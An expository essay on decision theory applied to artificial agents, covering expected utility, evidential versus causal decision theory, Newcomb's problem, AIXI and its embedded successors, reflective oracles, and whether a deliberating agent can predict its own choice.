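# Decision theory for advanced artificial agents: the open questions and how philosophy, computer science and economics address them

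## What does decision theory assume about an agent?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists all work on it. An "agent" is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program. The normative branch sets standards for good choices and leaves the study of how people actually choose to psychologists. These standards are fairly minimal, and someone devoted to collecting bottle caps can meet them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, they concern how an agent's beliefs, desires and preferences fit together, not whether the desires are worthy or the beliefs sensible.

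Twentieth-century theorists developed most of decision theory with humans in mind. They implicitly assumed that each agent exists only once and that nobody can run an agent through the same choice beforehand to see what it does. These assumptions need not hold for software. A developer can copy a program, inspect it, give it the same choice a thousand times and edit it between runs, so some puzzles that philosophers invented as thought experiments become design questions.

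### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists usually set out a decision as a table. Each row is an act, something the agent can do. Each column is a state, a way the world might be that affects the result and that the agent does not control. Each cell holds the outcome the agent gets if it performs that act in that state. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* gave the theory its best-known form, identified an act with its whole row, a function that assigns an outcome to every state.

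| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | very comfortable walk | miserable wet walk |
| Walk with umbrella | comfortable walk | comfortable walk |

To choose between the rows, the agent needs a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, which is a number that measures how much the agent values it. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The orthodox rule is to pick an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other. Suppose the very comfortable walk has utility 10, the comfortable one 6 and the wet one 0. Taking the umbrella gives 6 whatever the weather. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so by this rule the agent should leave it. With a 50% chance, the expected utility of leaving it falls to 5,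 so the agent should take it.

The numbers 10, 6 and 0 are only partly arbitrary. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring utility with lotteries. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero and unit of the scale are still arbitrary, as with temperature, and the method doesn't let us compare her utilities with someone else's.

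### What the representation theorems show

The standard argument that an agent should care about averages comes from representation theorems, which derive the expected utility rule from conditions on preferences.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem (1944) covers lotteries with known odds. It shows that an agent ranks lotteries as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The agent must rank every pair of lotteries (completeness), and its rankings must contain no cycles (transitivity). It must not consider any outcome so bad that it would give up a gain to avoid even the smallest chance of that outcome (continuity). Its preference between two lotteries must not depend on what they have in common (independence).

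Savage's theorem drops the assumption that the odds are known. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his six axioms, those preferences alone yield both a utility function and a single probability function that can represent the agent's beliefs.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a different theory in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem behind it. The theory treats acts, states and outcomes as propositions, statements that can be true or false. An agent's acts are the propositions it has the power to make true. An agent whose preferences meet Bolker's conditions can again be described as maximising an expected value, but the preferences determine its beliefs less precisely. Two probability functions can fit the same preferences yet differ on which of two events is more likely.

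None of this requires the agent to do any calculations. *Decision Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, treats expected utility as a way to assess the results of a decision procedure, which leaves open what procedure the agent should run. The theorems also don't guarantee that an agent's bets match its beliefs, even when the bets are perfectly consistent with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a muddled gambler who bets as if a coin had a 60% chance of heads, although past tosses have led him to believe the chance is 40%.

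Not everyone accepts the axioms, either. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. An agent that prefers A to C, C to B and B to A will pay a little to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and end up with A again but less money. Independence is harder to defend. In a case due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people choose $2,400 for certain over a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people choose a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so independence forbids this combination of choices. Many of those who choose this way see nothing irrational in it, even on reflection.

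### Two ways to weigh an act

Savage's formula gives each state one probability, whatever the agent does. This works for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect whether it rains. It fails for a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. She ignores that studying makes a pass more likely. One solution is to choose states that no act affects. The other is to let the probability of a state vary with the act, which leads to two versions of the theory because "the probability of the state if the agent does this" can mean two things.

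Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes it to mean the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

The sum runs over the states S, U is utility, and P(S | A) equals P(S & A) divided by P(A), which is defined only if the agent gives the act A a probability above zero. The formula is essentially Jeffrey's, and it ranks an act by how good it would be to learn that one had performed it.

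Causal decision theory (CDT) puts a causal probability in the same place:

EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A & S)

Here "A > S" stands for the conditional "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain". Robert Stalnaker suggested the formula in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published it in 1978. Lewis's own version, from 1981, does without the conditionals:

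EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K & A)

Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present actions. The two causal formulas agree in ordinary cases, and both rank an act by its expected effects.

EDT and CDT differ when what an act is evidence for differs from what it causes. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, though the first toss does not affect the second. The theories agree about the student, since studying is both evidence of passing and a cause of it. The representation theorems cannot settle which formula is right. In 1999 James Joyce proved a general one that yields either theory, depending on how one interprets its probabilities.

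### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the most famous case of disagreement, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time, both about agents who take one box and about agents who take two. Nothing the agent does now changes what is in the boxes.

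| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | nothing |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If utility simply tracks dollars, EDT's formula gives:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

In CDT, the forecast is already fixed and the choice has no influence on it. Let q be the agent's probability that the forecast was "one box". Taking one box then has an expected value of q × $1,000,000. Taking two boxes has an expected value of q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which equals q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking two boxes is therefore better by $1,000 for every value of q. In the table, the lower row has the higher payoff in each column, so decision theorists say that taking two boxes dominates taking one.

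EDT favours taking one box even when the predictor is far less accurate than 99%. Let p be the predictor's accuracy. EDT values one box at p × $1,000,000 and two boxes at $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000, so it favours one box whenever p exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. The threshold is so low because the $1,000,000 that depends on the prediction is a thousand times the sum in the transparent box.

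The choice of columns also affects the result. If we relabel them "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", neither row dominates any more. With 99% and 1% as the probabilities of these columns, Savage's formula gives $990,000 and $11,000, the same figures as EDT. This is a problem for a causal theorist because, with the forecast fixed, the agent's own choice determines whether the predictor is right. Lewis avoided this problem by allowing only dependency hypotheses as columns.

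A Newcomb-like problem is any choice in which the agent's act is evidence about something that matters and that the act does not cause. Such problems can arise in ordinary settings. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's medical examples, a disease and a pleasant habit share a cause, so the habit is a sign of the disease but does not contribute to it.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the twin version an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, and each knows this. They cannot communicate. With these payoffs to the agent whose choice the rows show, mutual cooperation brings +1 to each player and mutual defection 0:

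| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +1 | −1 |
| Defect | +2 | 0 |

Gibbard and Harper, and separately Lewis, pointed out that each player here faces a Newcomb problem, with the twin's choice replacing the forecast. If the copies are sure to match, EDT values cooperation at +1 and defection at 0. CDT uses the same probability q that the twin cooperates for both options, so cooperation is worth 2q − 1 and defection is worth 2q. Defection is therefore better by 1 for any q.

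Accuracy matters more in this game than in Newcomb's problem. If the other player makes the matching choice with probability m, EDT assigns an expected payoff of 2m − 1 to cooperating and 2 − 2m to defecting, so it recommends cooperating only when m is above 75%. Old friends might not match each other's choices that often. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a later rival to both, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs or someone predicts it. FDT therefore recommends cooperation between exact copies.

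### Where artificial agents break the assumptions

The tables and formulas above rest on many assumptions about the agent, few of which appear among the axioms. Most are built into the set-up, in which the agent is separate from the world and has one fixed utility function and unlimited time to apply it. People already depart from this picture, since they forget things, change their minds and have friends who can predict some of their choices. But friends can predict them only roughly, and no person has ever had to deal with an exact duplicate, whereas software is routinely copied and inspected.

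The deepest of these assumptions is perhaps that the agent is separate from the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the standard agent to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller and never has to think about his own brain. A program that frees memory on the server running it lacks this separation, because it could shut itself down and its decision is itself a fact about the server. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalises this situation by treating the environment as a computation that also runs the agent. An agent that can reason about itself as part of its environment may be able to work out what it will do. It is then unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it did something else.

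A decision table also assumes that only one agent makes each decision. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can run as many instances at the same time. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have, Askell and Carlsmith warn that its errors may be duplicated across conversations. If a thousand instances get the same request and reason in the same way, it is unclear whether each of them decides one case or all thousand. The twin prisoner's dilemma is a small model of that situation, and researchers already test language models on it. One test question in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes two exact copies who play the game without seeing each other's move. Decision theorists need to work out how an agent should choose when its choice is also, in some sense, its copies' choice.

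Newcomb's predictor seemed far-fetched because the agent's reasoning was private. If the agent is a program, a developer can predict its choice by running a copy on the same input the day before. The prediction will be perfect if the program is deterministic and the input is identical. If the program uses random numbers, the prediction will sometimes be wrong, but its accuracy can easily exceed the 50.05% threshold. Developers can also study the program's internal workings. Askell and Carlsmith mention interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network as it computes, among the kinds of study that Claude undergoes. These possibilities raise the questions of how an agent should act towards someone who can predict it, and whether agents that can read one another's code can use this to cooperate.

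The theory takes the utility function as given and assumes it stays fixed. But Claude's character came from training, and further training could change it. Anthropic's researchers can also steer the model by intervening directly on its internal workings. An agent in this position may have to choose between acts that would leave it with different goals. Nothing in Savage's table determines whether it should judge those acts by its current goals or by the ones it would end up with. The same problem arises when an agent can rewrite its own design. Both cases raise the question of when an agent should accept changes to itself.

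The assumption that computation uses no resources is easy to overlook, because the theory assesses choices without specifying how to make them. Savage's agent has preferences over every function from states to outcomes. With ten states and ten outcomes, there are already ten billion such functions, and his theorem needs infinitely many states. Anyone building an agent has to supply a procedure for choosing, and running it takes time and computing power. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent has to decide how much computation, money and human attention to spend on deciding. A coding agent that pays for every test run must judge whether another run is worth the price, and making that judgement also takes computing time. What counts as a good decision for a machine with limited resources is therefore a separate question.

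Last, the standard agent knows which decision it is facing, and when. It may be unsure what the world is like, but not about its own place in it. Philosophers describe that place with "centred worlds", which specify who the agent is and where and when its decision arises, as well as everything else that is true. An instance of Claude can begin a conversation with no memory of any earlier one, and Askell and Carlsmith concede that training environments can be hard to tell apart from real use. Suppose a developer gives one request to 999 instances in tests and to one instance in real use, and every instance sees the same words. Each could know those numbers exactly and still have to choose its answer without knowing which of the thousand it is, and so whether its answer will reach a real user.

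## What kinds of agent do theorists analyse?

The standard theory's agent is separate from its world and has unlimited time to think. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an exact mathematical definition of such an agent, which he named AIXI. Nobody can build AIXI, but much of the formal work on agents that are part of their worlds starts from it, because it shows precisely which assumptions have to change.

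### AIXI

AIXI and its environment take turns. At each step the agent sends out an action a, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation o and a reward r. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible between the present step, k, and the end of its life, step m. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every program that could be producing its percepts. It picks its next action by this formula:

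aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after "max" and "Σ" show what each operation ranges over. The last sum covers the programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition means that q, given the agent's whole sequence of actions, outputs exactly that sequence of observations and rewards.

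The formula is easiest to read from the right. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the chance of writing q by tossing a coin for each bit, so short programs get more weight than long ones. Suppose every press of a button has produced a reward so far. A 100-bit program in which the button always produces a reward and a 110-bit program in which it stops tomorrow both fit the record, but the first has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of the second. AIXI learns because programs that got a past percept wrong fail the condition and drop out. The square brackets hold the total reward from now on. The rest of the formula looks ahead to step m, averaging over the environment's possible responses and taking the agent's best option at each step.

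This way of weighting programs, the Solomonoff prior, gives a strong guarantee about prediction. Measured in bits, AIXI's total prediction error never exceeds that of a given 100-bit program by more than about 100 bits, however long the agent lives. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this holds even if no program generates the real world, since the programs then serve as competing forecasters. But the guarantee doesn't cover AIXI's actions, and the known results about how well it acts assume that the true environment is one of its hypotheses.

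That assumption fails for any world that contains AIXI. Computing the last sum exactly would require knowing which programs reproduce the record and which run forever without finishing their output, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. A computer can still approximate the sum from below by running more programs for longer. It cannot approximate AIXI's choices this way, because they depend on which of several sums is larger, and a program that finishes late can reverse the comparison. AIXI's hypotheses include only things that a computer can run or approximate from below, so AIXI cannot represent a world that contains itself or a second AIXI.

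### Agents inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI dualistic. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. They list four features of such an agent. It has no clear input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. These features are hard to separate. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and then it is unclear where the agent's outputs enter the world.

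They divide the study of such agents into four subproblems:

- **Decision theory:** how to choose an act when the choice is just another fact about the world. In their five-and-ten problem, an agent that can prove things about itself takes $5 when it could have had $10.
- **Embedded world-models:** how to model a world that is too big to fit inside the model.
- **Robust delegation:** how to build, or turn into, a more capable successor that still pursues the original goals.
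- **Subsystem alignment:** how to keep the agent's own parts from working towards different ends.

AIXI avoids the first problem because it treats the environment as a function from actions to percepts, and the second because it is larger than anything it models. The last two do not arise because AIXI has no successors or parts.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in giving up this separation. In the most extreme of their 2012 models, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, grant that this seems to capture every problem of embedding, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions can serve as a theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object instead that Orseau and Ring define an agent's intelligence from the point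 of view of a designer outside the universe who chooses which agent to put in it. An agent already inside the universe can't take that point of view, so the model describes the agent's situation but not how it should reason.

### The grain of truth

Other researchers have kept AIXI's method of updating probabilities over a fixed set of hypotheses, but have tried to enlarge the set to include hypotheses about worlds that contain the agent itself. They want the agent to have a "grain of truth", which means that it gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero.

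A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it could meet. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied endlessly repeated games in which each player gives some probability to the policies that the others really follow, and plays its best response to its own beliefs. They showed that play in these games comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own policy.

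The condition is surprisingly hard to meet. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player believes that the other follows a policy from a certain set. Most policies in the set cooperate until a given round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The set also includes the policy that has no such round and defects only after the other player does. A player with this belief does best to cooperate until the opponent's defection looks close enough, and then to defect. That behaviour is also in the set, so two such players have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever. If the set also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the set, and the players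 are no longer guaranteed a grain of truth.

Adding the missing policy to a player's set of hypotheses doesn't help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that a new hypothesis changes that player's beliefs and may change its best response. The new response may be missing from the other player's set, and adding it there starts the same process again. The theory needs a set of hypotheses that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

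### Reflective oracles

The first large set of this kind came from an idea in computability theory. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever halt. Ordinary oracles form a hierarchy, because a machine with a halting oracle can tell whether ordinary machines halt, but not whether machines with the same oracle do. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to remove this hierarchy. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult that same oracle.

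Each question is whether a machine T, given an input x, outputs 1 with a probability above some number p. If T always produces an output, the oracle must answer yes when the true probability is above p and no when it is below p. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer and may choose at random.

The last rule prevents a paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, so either answer is wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, which is the one case in which the oracle may randomise. No other mixture works, because the machine's probability would then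 differ from 1/2 and the oracle would have to give a definite answer.

Leike and colleagues proved that this randomness makes the oracle less powerful. No single machine can reliably work out which programs halt whichever reflective oracle it is given. They also proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means that a program can print a series of provisional answers that converges to the right one, although nobody can tell from the output how close it is. Their program searches for a sequence of partial oracles that it can extend for ever. Each partial oracle gives approximate answers to a finite number of questions. Their proof dealt with machines that output 0 or 1, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result to any finite set of outputs.

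An AIXI with such an oracle can use all the machines that consult the same oracle as its hypotheses. The agent is itself such a machine, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain it or several agents like it. Wyeth and Hutter consider this reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach, partly because an ordinary computer can approximate it more easily than the original AIXI.

Even so, a grain of truth doesn't ensure that the agent acts well. In some environments a single wrong action does permanent damage. If an agent's prior makes a harmless action look this dangerous, the agent will never try it and so never learn that the prior was misleading. Leike and colleagues show that agents can avoid this problem by Thompson sampling, in which they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act on it for a while. If all the agents in an unknown computable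 environment do this, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. But because the exploration is random, an agent may try an action that disables it.

### Agents that predict themselves

Reflective AIXI can appear in its own hypotheses, but it has no beliefs about what it will do next. It plans as if all its later actions were still open. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about the policy it is running. It uses the second set to predict its future actions, then picks the present action with the highest expected reward given those predictions. This takes much less work than planning every future action. It can still lead to long-range planning, because the agent can learn from its record of earlier improvements to expect more of them.

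Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI if certain conditions hold. One is that its hypotheses include its own policy, which reflective oracles can ensure. Another, roughly, is that an unusual action does not make the agent's expected later play much worse compared with the best possible play. They conjectured that all reasonable sets of hypotheses meet this second condition. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this by constructing, for a suitable choice of universal machine, a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never converges to the best plan, even though it has a grain of truth.

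Self-AIXI also updates its beliefs about its own policy using only its actions, and its beliefs about the world using only its percepts. It would therefore ignore useful evidence if other agents in its environment shared its design.

The most direct remedy is to use a single set of hypotheses for everything. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. Its hypotheses, again weighted by simplicity, predict the full record of alternating actions and percepts. Other researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail. One danger is that a hypothesis can lose weight for predicting the agent's actions badly even if it describes the world perfectly, because the agent reweights each hypothesis by how well it predicted both actions and percepts.

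Wyeth and Hutter found a case where learning does fail. In their example, each percept is a copy of the agent's action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct next percept keeps falling short of 1 by some fixed margin, and the probability it gives to the whole true sequence of percepts shrinks to zero. The original AIXI does not have this problem, because its hypotheses don't have to account for its own actions.

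Part of the trouble is that some programs stop producing output partway through, so joint AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Normalising the probabilities, by dividing each by their sum, makes them add up to 1. With that change, the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter think the result probably does not extend to environments that involve chance, but this is an open problem.

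It is also unknown whether Joint AIXI would ever fail in this way when it picks its own actions. The proof lets an adversary pick them, and no program can generate the sequence that causes the failure. But no program in Joint AIXI's set of hypotheses generates the actions it picks itself either, so its definition does not rule out the failure.

### Embedded Bayesian agents

Meulemans and colleagues combine the single set of hypotheses with a grain of truth. They call each hypothesis a universe. A universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its percepts, and so describes the agent and everything around it together. If h is the record so far, taking action a changes the weight w of each universe to

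w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

where ρ is the average prediction of all the universes, weighted by their current probabilities. A second update of the same form follows when the percept arrives. The agent therefore learns about the world from its own actions.

Suppose, for example, that an agent is about to play a single prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that probably works the way it does. It gives a 45% probability to the universe where both cooperate, 45% to the one where both defect, and 5% to each of the two where only one cooperates. If it considers cooperating, it excludes the universes in which it defects, and the probability that the opponent cooperates rises from 50% to 0.45/0.50 = 90%. If it considers defecting, that probability falls to 10%. With the payoffs used for the twin prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 0.2. An agent that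 kept its beliefs about itself and its opponent separate would stay at 50% in both cases, and would value cooperation at 0 and defection at 1.

This is evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues chose deliberately. The same universes would also support a causal agent, which would update on percepts but not on its own actions. They prefer the evidential version because it makes new forms of cooperation possible, including new kinds of equilibrium between similar agents, and because current AI models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities. They also argue that an embedded agent's choice is part of how the universe unfolds, so it makes little sense to model that choice as an intervention from outside. A defender of causal decision theory can accept that the agent is part of the world and still reject this conclusion. Embedding an agent makes the evidence in its actions available,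 but does not settle whether the agent should choose by that evidence.

The main theorem about prediction applies the merging result behind Kalai and Lehrer's work to universes. Let υ be the true universe. The agent has a grain of truth if there is a constant C > 0 such that ρ(h) ≥ C × υ(h) for every possible record h. This holds whenever υ is one of the hypotheses, with C equal to its prior weight. By this theorem, if the agent has a grain of truth, its predictions about the entire future, including its own actions, converge with probability 1 to those of υ, even if the other agents in the world are learning and changing.

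But the true universe contains the agent, so changing the agent's prior may change its behaviour, and therefore the universe that the prior has to include. Meulemans and colleagues address this in two ways, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new device, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor answers queries about the average prediction ρ, even though some of the universes in that average contain agents that consult the inductor. Reflective oracles may assign arbitrary outputs to machines that never produce any, which the inductor avoids. However, it requires all the agents to share one prior, and none can plan over an infinite future except by approximation.

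The framework also gives an agent a reason to expect other agents similar to itself. A simplicity prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Suppose describing the agent takes 1,000 bits and describing the rest of the world takes 1,200 bits, of which 1,000 describe a second agent. If the two agents have nothing in common, describing the universe takes about 2,200 bits. If they run the same program, one description serves for both, and about 1,200 bits are enough. The universe with the shared program then gets roughly 2^1,000 times the weight it would get if the agent treated its own program and the rest of the world as independent.

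Meulemans and colleagues prove that beliefs under a Solomonoff prior are always linked in this way, whichever universal machine defines the program lengths, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong. They show only that some combinations of agent and world are more probable together than they would be if independent, not that most universes contain similar agents, and their proof relies on rather contrived examples. Linked beliefs can make predictions worse in a world where the agents happen to differ, but averaged over the agent's own prior, they predict at least as well as separate beliefs.

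### What these models leave out

Linked beliefs can also make the old trap worse. An embedded agent may believe that departing from its usual policy would be strong evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. It then keeps to that policy and never learns that the belief is false. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, there are beliefs that make that policy the agent's best response. The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because an agent can make accurate predictions about the path it takes without learning anything about the paths it avoids.

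By Demski and Garrabrant's four marks, all these successors to AIXI are only partly embedded. They can represent themselves, and they run on the same kind of machine as their worlds. But most of them still exchange actions and percepts in strict alternation, and they all rely on unlimited computation, which lets them know everything that follows from their beliefs. A real agent may know the rules of its world exactly and still be unable to work out what they imply. The models also do not cover how an agent should improve itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an open question even for reflective AIXI, since an agent with unlimited computing power has little to gain from a better design.

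Demski and Garrabrant defend studying programs that nobody could run as a way to understand the ones that people do run. They add that a model can become so intractable that it no longer resembles the thing it should explain. A model that assumes unlimited computation may have this problem, because limited computation is a large part of what makes embedding hard.

Current AI systems also differ considerably from embedded Bayesian agents. Large language models resemble these agents in one respect, since a single model can predict both incoming text and its own next action. But developers train language models by making small adjustments on batches of separate episodes, whereas the ideal agent updates exactly on one continuous history. Meulemans and colleagues consider it an open problem whether training can approximate that kind of learning well enough to give reliable forecasts in a changing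 world.

Theorists also study agents that depart from the dualistic ideal in one particular respect. Six types matter most for artificial systems:

| Agent | How it departs from the ideal | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | It has limited time and computing power | Which program makes the best use of them? |
| Copied | It runs as several instances | Does each instance choose for itself or for all of them? |
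| Transparent | Others can read its code or predict its acts | How should it act towards those who can? |
| Updateless | It follows the policy that looked best before its present information came in | Should it keep to that policy after learning more? |
| Self-modifying | It can change its own design or goals | Which changes should it accept? |
| Trained | Its behaviour comes from training, not from a decision rule that someone wrote down | Which decision theory, if any, does it follow? |

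## Can an agent predict its own choice while making it?

The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues assign a probability to each action they might take next, and then choose one. Some philosophers deny that a rational agent can do both at once. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) is the best-known defence of this view. On this view, a diner can estimate in the afternoon how likely she is to order red wine that evening, and her friends can still estimate it while she is deciding, but she should have no such estimate herself during that time.

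Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) distinguishes two versions of the claim. On the weak thesis, someone who is choosing is never certain that she will take a given option, or that she won't. On the strong thesis, she doesn't assign probabilities to her options at all. The weak thesis is fairly easy to accept, since someone who is sure what she will do has little left to decide. The dispute is mostly about the strong thesis, which Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defend.

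### The betting argument

Their main argument starts from the idea that bets measure belief. If a bet pays $100 if it rains, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it for $45, then her probability of rain is 45%. This is her betting rate, the price divided by the prize.

Spohn argued that betting rates can't measure the probabilities a person assigns to her own acts. Suppose she prefers act B to act A, and it would take a gain of more than $4 to change her mind. A bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she does A would gain her $5, so she should buy it and do A. A bet that costs $4 and pays $6 if she does A would gain her $2, so she should refuse it. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, but her choice depends on the net gain. She therefore has no betting rate for A and, Spohn concludes, no probability for it.

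Rabinowicz points out that this assumes she is certain to do A once she has bought the bet. If she might not do A, she also has to consider how much she would lose. The argument still works if she thinks she would probably do A, because the offer of the bet then already makes A more likely, so the bet can't measure how likely A was before. But a bet on what she will drink next Tuesday would affect next Tuesday's choice in the same way, and Levi accepts that people can have probabilities for their future choices.

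Levi's own argument treats the act and the bet as a single choice. Suppose option A is worth 10 to an agent and option B is worth 6, and a bet pays 5 if she does A. At any price below 5, her best plan is to buy the bet and do A. Her fair price is therefore 5, a betting rate of 100%. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will do A, and by the weak thesis B is no longer one of her options. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every choice, which would leave a theory of rational choice with nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent assigns probabilities to her options.

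A person can be willing to accept a package but not one part of it on its own. In Rabinowicz's example, a driver behind a slow vehicle is ready to swerve and accelerate, but would not accelerate if she doubted that she would swerve. Levi replies that she cannot have such a doubt, because she controls both actions. He may be right, but then the price an agent will pay for the bet reflects her preference for A and does not show what she expected to do before anyone offered it.

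The weakest premise is that probabilities are betting rates. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he had a million dollars riding on it. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue more generally that a bettor is guided by a belief that already allows for the bet's influence, which can differ from her belief about the event itself. If offering a bet changes an agent's degree of belief, that doesn't show she had none before the offer.

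Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not interfere with the diner's choice. She agrees to a fixed price for a bet that she will order red wine, and the other party will decide whether she buys or sells the bet. If she has no idea which they will pick, the deal gives her no new reason to order red or to avoid it. If she also judges the deal by its worst case, she will accept only when the price divided by the prize equals her probability that she will order red. Such a deal would be hard to arrange, but it shows that a probability for one's own option can have a definite link to betting.

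Spohn also has a simpler argument, that the probabilities an agent assigns to its own options play no part in its choice. People choose the act they like best, however likely they were to choose it. Levi agrees. He grants that an agent could have such probabilities without being incoherent, but holds that they could not help determine the expected value of its options. Rabinowicz answers that they can help a person decide which options are worth thinking about. He also asks why she should discard a harmless estimate that she had good evidence for an hour ago.

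Discarding an agent's probabilities for its own choices would have odd consequences. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for his wife worrying either. He also can't have one for the choice of a twin who is sure to choose as he does.

### Two ways of knowing what one will do

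The philosopher James Joyce goes further and holds that deliberation requires beliefs about one's own choice. On his account, an intention involves a belief that makes itself true. As the red wine starts to look better, the diner grows more confident that she will decide on it, and this confidence is evidence that she will. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, concludes that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. But he thinks "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a bad argument.

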